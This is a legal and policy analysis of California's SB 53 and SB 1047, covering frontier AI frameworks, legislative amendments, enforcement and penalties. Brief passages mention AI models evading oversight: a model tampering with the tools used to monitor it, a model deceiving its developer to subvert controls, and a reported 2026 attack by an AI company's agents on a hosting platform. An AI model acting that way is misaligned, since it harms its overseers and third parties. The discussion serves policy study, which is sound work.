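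The lab would probably fail under reasonable care too, but it would have more arguments available. American courts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they do not let an industry set its own standard. In the classic case, two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost the barges they were towing in a storm in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tugs at the time carried them. A federal appeals court held the owner responsible anyway, because radios were cheap and useful and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

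Some of the factors listed in SB 1047 favor the lab, which faithfully followed a protocol comparable to its competitors'. Others count against it, because the protocol was poor and the lab did not investigate the risk rigorously. To win, the Attorney General would have needed experts to persuade a judge or jury that a reasonable lab would have done what no lab was doing. That would have been possible, especially if a better test would have cost little, but harder than showing that a bad test gives little assurance.

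If one of the six developers had adopted and published a demanding laboratory test, anyone could have compared the protocols and seen that the other five were weaker. Publication and the duty of care would then have reinforced each other, because one careful developer could have raised the legal standard of care for the others. The same comparison would have given the developers some legal protection as long as all six protocols stayed weak.

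The standards differ more clearly in the opposite case, where a lab does everything right and still doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Suppose a reasonable person would accept a one-in-a-million chance that a model causes mass casualties, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance. After the best tests available, the lab's experts think the model is 80 percent likely to be at the lower level and 20 percent likely to be at the higher one. The lab has taken reasonable care over its tests, but it can offer little assurance. The release ban is also a problem for the lab, because the overall chance of mass casualties is 0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about one in 5,000. That is 200 times the acceptable level, and nearly all of it comes from the lab's uncertainty about whether the model is at the higher level. So the ban would have preserved much of what reasonable assurance had required, at least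 for a lab that was honest about what it didn't know.

SB 53 kept the published, self-written plan but has no equivalent of either standard, or of the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The *Section-By-Section Summary* had already emphasized in 2024 that developers were free to decide how to carry out their protocols. The new law still uses the word "reasonable", but applies it to companies' statements. According to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, late amendments excused false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the lab with the multiple-choice test described the test accurately in its framework, used it as described and released the model, the test's weakness would not by itself put the lab in breach.

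## The duty to publish and follow a framework in SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers its frontier models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects listed in the bill. The rules on updates, new models and in-house use all build on this framework.

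### Write, implement, comply with, publish

The company must write a set of "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol is a procedure that people can carry out, so a page of principles probably wouldn't count. A company counts as a frontier developer from the start of training, so a large company needs a framework before it has a finished model.

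"Implement" and "comply with" overlap but differ. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every model before release. It implements the promise by appointing the committee and giving it staff and a procedure. If it then releases one model without the committee's review, it could argue that it had implemented the framework, but it wouldn't have complied with it. In July 2025 the bill had only the other three verbs. Legislators had added "comply with" by 2 September, according to a floor analysis of that date, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

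The company must publish the framework on its website, but it may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General would need to rely on ordinary powers of investigation.

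### The ten subjects

| Subject | What the company must describe | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it builds national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds | How it defines and tests for the levels of capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, in several tiers if it likes | Where the levels lie |
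| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in light of those tests | Which safeguards to use, and how well they must work |
| Release decisions | How it reviews the tests and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house | Which results would stop a release |
| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards | Whom to hire, for how long, and with what access |
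| Updates | How it revisits the framework, what triggers a change, and when a modified model needs a new transparency report | The triggers |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights against tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders | The level of protection |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | The response, apart from a separate duty to report |
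| Governance | How it makes sure that its staff carry out these processes | Who is in charge, and what authority they have |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | The tests and the limits |

The statute requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each of the ten subjects, but it doesn't require a particular result for any of them. For example, a company must describe how it sets a threshold for help with weapons, but the statute doesn't specify what that threshold should be.

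The thresholds were added to the bill in July 2025 at the request of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies were already using them. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing, argues that outside experts could check the companies' reports by testing models against published thresholds. The committee also wanted each company to list the actions it would take on reaching each threshold. The final law requires each company to describe only how it applies mitigations based on its assessments.

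A second analysis from September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply by saying it does not do these things. That reading is plausible for outside assessors, since a developer could truthfully write that it uses none. It is less plausible for testing and safeguards, because a document without any protocols for assessing or mitigating risk would not meet the statute's definition of a framework. A developer therefore probably needs some procedure for both testing and safeguards, but the law does not require the procedures to be good.

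This loose form suited what the industry was already doing. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July, his office presented it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic, which was supporting the bill by September, wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. Those companies had chosen different thresholds and safeguards, so a law requiring each of them to describe its own approach could cover them all without making many of them change it. According to the statute's findings, legislation was still needed because not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

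### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not define "material". The developer may weaken or strengthen its framework without anyone's permission.

Suppose a company's framework promises outside testers four weeks with every new model. A competitor pulls ahead, so on 1 March the company cuts this to one week. It releases a model on 10 March and publishes the revised framework on 30 March, explaining that four weeks had become too slow. The company has met the deadline, but the public learned of the weaker rule nearly three weeks after the release. The model's transparency report might have revealed the change sooner, because it has to cover the extent of outside testing.

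It is less clear whether the company broke its framework on 10 March. The Attorney General could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. The company would reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish a change it has already made, which implies that the change takes effect first. The statute doesn't settle the point, so a careful company would publish before relying on a weaker rule.

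Like SB 53, SB 1047 gave developers 30 days to publish a materially changed safety plan. But SB 1047 still required the new plan to provide for reasonable care against critical harm, which limited how far a developer could weaken it. Under SB 53, the main check is that the developer must publish a justification for the change. The justification need not be persuasive, but journalists, customers and competitors can read it.

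### When a company releases a model

A company must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation doesn't count.

Every frontier developer has to report seven basic facts:

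- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. It can put all this in a system card or model card, which companies commonly publish with a new model.

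These summaries connect the general promises in the framework to a particular product. If a company's framework says it tests whether each model can help with cyberattacks, a reader can look in the report for the test and its result. But the reader may not learn much about how the test worked, because the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. It only encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice.

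The July version would have required companies to disclose considerably more. They would have had to publish the results themselves instead of summaries, along with how long outside testers had the model, whether they were independent and what limits the company put on their work. After the committee's amendments, a company would also have had to explain why it decided to release the model and describe the limitations of its assessments. Under the final law, the framework describes how the company makes such decisions in general, but the company doesn't have to give its reasons for any particular decision.

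### Models that stay in-house

A company that lets only its own engineers use its strongest model has not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave this as a reason for separate rules on internal use, since the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released. For instance, a model that writes much of a company's software could tamper with the tools the company uses to monitor it.

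The framework covers such models in two places, under release decisions and under internal use. A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the office in writing.

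The words "any assessment" limit this duty. The company has to summarize the assessments it makes, but the clause does not require it to make one or to test for anything in particular. How often the company examines its in-house models depends on what it promised in its framework. SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned most in-house use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

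### From July to September 2025

For its first six months, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules on 8 July, and on 16 July the privacy committee voted 10 to 0 to strengthen the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee narrowed it at the end of August, as Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) reports. On 5 September the bill's authors rewrote much of it on the Assembly floor. The changes were so large that the bill had to go back to the privacy committee. The committee approved it 12 to 1, and the full Assembly 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

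| Provision | 8 July text | With the 16 July amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "In specific detail" | "In specific detail" | How the company "approaches" each subject |
| Regular review of the company's plan | None | None | Yearly |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Published if the release would pose a catastrophic risk | Published for every release | Not required |
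| Assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always a reportable incident | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if somebody dies or is injured |
| A model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | No report | Reportable incident | No report |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

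Each year an independent auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own plan and where the plan was too unclear to tell, but not whether the plan was good enough. The report on unclear parts would still have given companies a reason to write plans that outsiders could check, and nothing in the final law replaces it. The committee compared a developer without outside oversight to a student grading their own exam. It delayed the audit requirement until 2030 because it anticipated the objection that there were too few qualified auditors.

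The signed law defines reportable incidents more narrowly than the July version of the bill, with some odd results. If criminals copied a frontier model's weights, they could run it without the company's safeguards. The July version would have required the company to report the theft within 15 days. The signed law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then the report may be too late to help. A company must still report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, even if nobody has been hurt, but now only when the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

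### Who asked for the changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" without matching each change to an objector. A letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups about the 8 July text is good evidence of who sought several of the changes. The groups objected to "in specific detail" and compared publishing security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. They wanted model cards with a "high-level summary" of evaluations in place of a new transparency report. They also objected to giving the Attorney General unchecked power to redefine which companies the law covered. The final text more or less gave them all of this, and it went further than their letter on whistleblowers. The groups had objected to counting contractors as employees but suggested a separate term that would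 have protected both, whereas the final law dropped contractors altogether.

The groups also wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional ones, and got an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They did not get broader grounds for redaction that would cover all confidential information, or a 60-day period for correcting violations. In September they thanked Wiener for the changes but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the floor analysis of the 5 September version, records that one of their remaining complaints was that a developer's duties should not extend to models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

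The groups wrote the letter before the committee added the audits, so it does not explain what happened to them. The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audits disappeared one version before the safety plan became a "frontier AI framework". This suggests that the Appropriations Committee removed them in its changes at the end of August, which fits the timing in Transformer's early September article, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Neither source identifies who asked for the removal. Transformer argues that, without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The loss of protection for contractors adds to this problem, since outside testers are among the people most likely to notice a broken promise.

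The evidence is better for the last round of changes, which dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of internal use on their websites. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing, Wiener describes working intensively with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Governor Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so his staff had considerable bargaining power.

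According to Transformer, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom in August to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law grants a small part of this request. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a company that follows them satisfies the state's reporting duty. European rules don't qualify, and the law offers no such substitute for the framework.

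### One risk under three texts

The differences between the designs are easiest to see with a single danger. Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so both bills apply to the company. Its testers find that the model gives untrained people some real help towards making a biological weapon, but they can't tell how much. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, and in tests it refuses 93 out of 100.

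Under the February 2024 text of SB 1047, the company could not have made a positive safety determination, because it couldn't reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability. It could still have released the model, but only if it had reasonable safeguards against critical harm and no unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer would then have had to certify the company's compliance every year and describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have.

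SB 1047 as passed would have regulated the company's conduct directly, without the determination. The company would have had to assess whether the model could materially enable mass casualties, take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk remained. If the Attorney General sued, a court, rather than the company, could have decided whether refusing 93 requests out of 100 was good enough.

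Under SB 53, whether a company may release a model depends on what its framework says. A company might promise not to release a model that gives untrained people real help with weapons until outside biologists have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Releasing the model without that test would break the law. If the company had instead promised only that its models would refuse at least 90 out of 100 dangerous requests in its own tests, the same release would comply with the framework as long as the model met that threshold. The law makes an exception for information that is publicly available from sources other than foundation models, so the company cannot excuse its model by showing that other chatbots give similar answers. The exception affects whether the danger counts as a catastrophic risk, not whether the company may release the model.

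In either case, the company would have to publish a summary of its assessment and the results when it released the model. Unless the company had grounds to redact these findings, readers could learn that testers had found the model gave real help with a weapon and that the safeguards sometimes failed.

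## How a company's own document becomes enforceable

SB 53 penalizes any large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a court would hold the company to whatever it had published. The law itself sets no safety standard for AI models. Before it, a lab that skipped a test it had promised might have embarrassed itself, but it usually owed the state nothing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who founded a nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project, as saying of AI companies that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", provided they then follow through.

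To write a legal limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon, for example, lawmakers would have to choose a test and a passing score, and both might be out of date within a year. Under SB 53, the companies make those choices instead and can revise them. Older uses of the same arrangement in privacy, food safety and pollution law give some idea of what to expect.

### Privacy policies as promises

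The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, federal law didn't require most of them to, but the Commission treated the policies as promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing members' details to outsiders after telling them it wouldn't do so without permission. GeoCities settled.

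Before California passed its Online Privacy Protection Act in 2003, a website without a privacy policy could not be held to one. The act requires commercial sites that collect Californians' personal information to post a policy covering listed subjects, and makes it unlawful to break that policy. SB 53 has much the same structure, but the two laws differ in what counts as a violation. A site violates the 2003 act only if it acts knowingly and willfully, or negligently and materially, while SB 53 sets no such condition for breaches of a framework.

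The record of these laws is mixed. In 2012 Facebook accepted a Commission order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The method can therefore produce a large penalty, but in this case only after the first order had failed to stop the conduct. California first sued under its 2003 act in 2012, against Delta Air Lines over an app with no privacy policy, and lost because federal airline law overrode the state's. Neither law requires a company to promise much privacy, so a site can comply by stating that it shares all its users' data with anyone.

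Deception law already covers what AI companies say about safety. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's assurances about secure, monitored testing were misleading. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a suit with a similar claim about false assurances to users. SB 53 adds a duty to make promises and makes breaking them unlawful in itself, so the state needn't show that anybody was likely to be misled or even read the document.

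### Plans that inspectors check

Food and chemical regulators have gone further than privacy regulators by also judging whether a firm's plan is any good. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the approach its name; other scholars had called it "enforced self-regulation". The paper divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A government can control how the firm acts by requiring a particular machine or method, or control its output by capping pollution or contamination. Under management-based regulation, it instead regulates planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for them.

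They argue that this makes most sense when officials can't easily measure the harm and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits both conditions. Officials can't measure a lab's safety by counting catastrophes, because none have happened. Testing methods also change from one model to the next.

Meat processing is a clear example of how a company's own document becomes enforceable. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal most bacteria. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required each plant to map its production process, find the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant must also monitor these limits and say what it will do when a reading is out of range. It chooses the limits itself and needs no approval in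 advance. But inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate. The department also sets its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much looser. It requires firms to study how to use less of these chemicals and write a plan, which a state-authorized planner certifies, but firms don't have to carry out the plan and the public can't read it.

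| Regime | Must the firm write a plan or policy? | Must it follow what it wrote? | Can the state reject it as too weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law, applied to privacy policies | No | Yes, if it made a promise | No |
| California's 2003 privacy act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Massachusetts toxics law | Yes | No | A state-authorized planner must certify it |
| Federal meat safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
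| SB 1047, final text | Yes | Yes | Yes, in court, under the duty of care |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only if it is not a compliant framework |

SB 53 therefore resembles the privacy act more than the meat rules. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes the government in management-based regulation as a "meta-regulator" that leaves firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate, though California kept little of that power.

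The evidence on results is thin but not all discouraging. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of Massachusetts facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans, although the law didn't require them to. The facilities reported on themselves, however, and one that carried out only some of its projects still counted. The state also designed the planning to find changes that made economic sense for the firm. Firms can save money by using less of a chemical, but AI developers rarely save money by delaying a model for another month of tests.

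A federal audit in 2002 found that meat inspectors, who were present in every plant under the department's jurisdiction, often didn't know enough about microbial contamination to evaluate the plants' plans. California has no inspectors in AI labs, and the subject is at least as technical. Coglianese and Nash's review of environmental programs, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concludes that such strategies can bring positive results, but that the results are probably too small or unreliable for the strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a related argument about SB 53, which provides for enforcement but sets no performance standards. It argues that disclosure disciplines conduct only when combined with both.

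### What the Attorney General must prove

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The state would have to show that its version of events is more likely true than not, as in most civil cases, but not that anyone was hurt.

| Violation | What the state must show | Does an honest mistake excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
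| No framework | The company is a large frontier developer and has not clearly and conspicuously published a compliant framework | No |
| Failure to follow the framework | A framework was in force, it required something, and the company did otherwise | No |
| False or misleading statement | The company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |

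A missing framework is the easiest violation to spot, since anyone can look at the company's website. Proving that the law applies to the company may be harder. Revenue is often public, but a company may not disclose how much computation it used, and the state would need evidence that the company used more than 10^26 operations. The legislature anticipated this difficulty. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

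The word "compliant" also lets the state challenge a published framework that omits a required subject. A company that wrote nine good chapters but none on internal use would be in violation. The state would have a much weaker case if the company had included a poor chapter on internal use.

To prove that a company failed to follow its framework, the state must show which version applied, what the relevant sentence meant and what the company did. Neither the company's state of mind nor the importance of the broken promise affects whether it broke the law. If a company promises in its framework to produce a report within ten days and takes eleven, the text of the penalty clause covers the delay, although the Attorney General would probably not sue and a court could set a very small penalty.

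The law requires companies to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, but the penalty clause is slightly narrower and mentions only failing to comply. Suppose a company promises that a review board will approve every release, never appoints the board, and has not yet released a model. It has plainly failed to implement the promise, but it is arguable whether it has already failed to comply. The state might do better to wait until the company releases a model or falsely states that the board exists.

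The ban on false statements, as the California Legislature wrote it, would cover a blog post or an interview as well as the framework and formal filings. It doesn't define "materially." The test in deception law is whether a claim would affect a customer's choice, but the people who read about catastrophic risk include officials, researchers and neighbors who will never be customers. A court could reasonably treat a statement as material if it would change how those readers judged the danger.

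Without audits, the state may struggle to learn of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Subpoenas may not produce much. In its suit against OpenAI, the state complains that its subpoenas yielded little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

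### The exception for good faith

A false or misleading statement does not violate SB 53 if the company made it "in good faith" and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An example of a false statement is an executive telling a newspaper that the company's model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, when a test completed the week before showed that it could.

If the executive had asked the testing team for its latest results and the team had mistakenly sent an old summary, the exception might well apply. If the executive believed the statement but hadn't asked anyone, it was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable. If the executive had seen the new result, the statement was dishonest, even if it might have looked sensible to an outsider.

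These examples assume that only the executive's knowledge matters, but the defendant is the company, which also employs the testing team. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, so the company might lose the exception even in the case of the outdated summary. The statute doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or who must prove good faith. In California, though, a party relying on an exception usually has to prove that it applies.

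SB 53 sets a lower standard of fault than the one for perjury under the early versions of SB 1047, so it covers a company that was honest but careless. But the company risks a civil penalty, rather than the officer risking prison.

The exception covers only statements. Suppose a lab finds a security hole in a model already on sale and rushes out a corrected version, skipping the two-week test its framework requires for every release. The lab had a good reason and told no lies, but it still broke its framework. Its reason would matter only when the court set the penalty. A careful lab would therefore write an emergency procedure into its framework.

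### Words the company chose

Supporters of this strategy can argue that a company knows what its own document means, understands the risks of its models better than a legislature does, and will promise something worth enforcing. If all three claims are true, the state gets a workable safety rule without having to write one.

The claim about meaning is the easiest to defend, because a company that wrote "we will test every model for ten days" can hardly complain that the rule surprised it. But a company can also choose wording that doesn't commit it to much. "We may delay a release if tests reveal serious risks" only permits a delay the company could already choose, so it could release the model immediately, even if tests revealed such risks, without violating the sentence.

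"We apply additional safeguards where appropriate" is harder to enforce, because someone has to decide what is appropriate. If the sentence refers to the company's own judgment, the company breaks it only by failing to consider the question, or by deciding that safeguards are appropriate and then leaving them out. If it refers to what a reasonable developer would think, the court would be applying something like reasonable care, a standard the legislature left out of SB 53. The state could cite the act's instruction that courts construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, or borrow the contract law rule that courts interpret unclear wording against whoever drafted it. But a framework isn't a contract with the state, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties for breaking an unclear rule, so the company would probably win a close case.

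Coglianese and Lazer describe the same difficulty in the regulation of toxic chemicals, where neither the firm nor the inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure is. They worry that some inspectors will get too close to the firms and resolve the ambiguity in the firms' favor. The federal Environmental Protection Agency avoided some of this ambiguity in its rules on chemical accidents by listing the situations that a plant's instructions must cover, including startup, normal operation and emergency shutdown. More detail makes a plan easier to check but takes away some of the flexibility that justified letting firms write their own plans.

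If every sentence about safeguards in a framework uses "may", the state has a better argument that the company failed to publish a compliant framework than that it breached the one it published. The statute requires a set of protocols, and a list of things the company might do is arguably not one.

### Who knows the risks

A lab has the model, the people who built it and the test results, and no state office has anything comparable. Coglianese and Lazer make the same assumption about firms in general, and add that firms have little motive to pay to find out about harms to other people or to reveal what they find.

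They illustrate this with a firm deciding whether to study its own operations. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000, to the firm, which will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on. The expected value becomes $100,000 − $200,000, a loss of $100,000, so the firm does not carry out the study.

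SB 53 is less likely to discourage companies from looking for risks, since a company doesn't have to adopt every safeguard it discovers, only those it has promised. It can study a risk thoroughly and leave the expensive remedy out of its framework. As a result, the published framework may never reflect the company's superior knowledge. Once a company has promised to withhold any model that fails a particular test, however, it has a reason to choose an easy test, and the incentive not to look returns.

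A company can also know more than the state and still not know enough. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of its AI agents' July 2026 attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

A clause about competitors shows another limit. A framework might state, "If another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, we may reduce our own to the same level." The company knows much less about its competitor's model than about its own. It would also be reducing its safeguards in response to the market, since the competitor's release has not made the company's model any safer.

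A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a poorly safeguarded model is part of the framework, so a company that uses it has complied. The Attorney General could argue only that the clause's condition wasn't met, perhaps because the competitor had safeguards that it didn't publicize. Using the clause isn't obviously a modification of the framework either, so the company may not have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If several companies have such clauses, they can all lower their safeguards in response to one release without violating their frameworks.

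A supporter might reply that one careful lab can't prevent a catastrophe by holding back while others sell the same capability. That may justify the company's policy, but it is a poor reason for the state to let the least careful competitor set the rule.

### The incentive to promise little

The weakest part of the argument is the expectation that companies will make substantive promises. Suppose two labs are equally reliable, and each fails to carry out a promised step 2 percent of the time. One promises 20 specific steps for each model, and the other promises three. If the failures are independent, the first lab has about a 33 percent chance of at least one breach per model (1 − 0.98^20), and the second has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.98^3). The first lab is probably safer, but it is more than five times as likely to break the law.

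Under SB 1047, a good protocol helped a company show reasonable care, which partly offset the legal risk of making extra promises. SB 53 gives no such credit for a demanding framework, so the simplest legal advice is to delete any promise that the law does not require.

Coglianese and Lazer predict much the same result. They write that if a regulator can't evaluate how firms plan, the plans will tend to minimize the firms' costs rather than maximize the benefit to society. They recommend making planning open enough for officials to check the data behind it. SB 53 opens part of the process by requiring summaries of risk assessments, but the state has no power to declare that a company drew the wrong conclusion from those assessments.

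A company can also remove a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a lab has promised an outside test of every model, then publishes a new framework without that promise, explaining that the test "no longer reflects the best science". The next day it releases a model without the test. The lab has broken no promise. But if internal messages show that its scientists still trusted the test and managers cut it to meet a deadline, the explanation may be a materially false statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. The state could then punish the lab for the false statement, though not for dropping the test.

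Privacy law is stricter about such changes. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading products, for applying a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. Safety frameworks have no point like data collection at which a promise becomes fixed, so a lab can start training a model under one framework and release it under another.

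A company could also keep its ambitious promises in a separate document. Forlini reports that OpenAI, for example, has a Preparedness Framework as well as the framework it published for legal purposes. This may protect a company less than it seems to. The statute defines a framework by its content, not its title, so the state could argue that a second document containing risk protocols is also part of the framework. Even if a court disagreed, false statements about following that document could still violate the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

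Companies do have reasons to promise more than the minimum. Business customers may want evidence that a model is safe, researchers may prefer to work for a careful lab, and anyone can compare a thin framework with competitors' frameworks. Major labs published safety policies before any law required it, which shows that these pressures are real. But breaking those promises carried no statutory penalty at the time, so the early policies are weak evidence of what companies will promise now. The pressures also work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the state most needs a rule for companies that don't.

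### From a published clause to a penalty

Suppose a company with $4 billion in annual revenue publishes a framework in February that includes this promise: "Before we release a frontier model, two outside teams will each have ten working days to test whether it can help with biological weapons. Our head of safety will read both teams' findings before approving the release." The clause is well suited to enforcement because it specifies who must do what, for how long and by when.

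In May the company gives two teams access to a new model. A server fault locks one team out after six working days. The launch date is already public, so the head of safety approves the release after reading one full report and one partial report. The company writes in its transparency report that "two outside teams completed the testing required by our framework".

An employee who manages biological risk sees the access records and tells the Attorney General. SB 53 protects that employee from retaliation, but it does not protect the outside testers, who also know what happened. The Attorney General subpoenas the records and sues.

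The claim that the company broke its framework is strong. The February version was still in force, it promised ten days, and one team had six. The company can say the fault was an accident, but the law doesn't require intent. A judge is unlikely to accept the argument that the team "had" ten days because nobody formally ended the test. By reading the partial report, the head of safety may have satisfied the second sentence of the clause, which doesn't say the findings must be complete.

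The claim about the transparency report is less certain. The statement was false, and it was probably material because outside testing is one of the few checks on the company's own results. If the report's author had relied on an email from the testing manager saying both teams had finished, the company could plausibly claim the good-faith exception. If the author had assumed the original schedule held, the company could show good faith but would struggle to show the statement was reasonable. The state could therefore lose this claim and still win the other.

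If it won both, the maximum would be $2 million. The statute doesn't list factors for judging severity. A court might impose a small fraction of that for an accident that caused no harm, especially if the second team later finished its work and found nothing. It might impose close to the maximum if a manager had cut off the team on purpose to protect the launch date. For this company, $2 million is 0.05 percent of annual revenue, or less than five hours' revenue.

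Suppose waiting for the second team would have cost the company $1 million a day, or $4 million in total, and the company saw a one in four chance of being caught. Its expected penalty would have been at most 0.25 × $2 million, or $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would have released the model on time.

The Attorney General might get more from an older law on unfair competition. The California Department of Justice's *People v. Hyundai*, from an unrelated case, sets out the state's power to seek court orders against unfair competition and a civil penalty for each act. Unfair competition in California includes unlawful business practices, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the state could probably ask a court to make the company finish the test. An order to keep the model off the market until then would worry the company far more than the fine. If the framework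 had promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", the same six days of testing would probably not have broken that promise, and the state would have had little basis for seeking an order.

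## Vagueness: would either standard have given fair notice?

A law can be void for vagueness because it gives no fair warning or because it invites arbitrary enforcement, but imprecision alone doesn't make it void. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the criminal part of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which courts had read to ban only unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on correctly guessing how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. But in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unreasonable" price for necessities.

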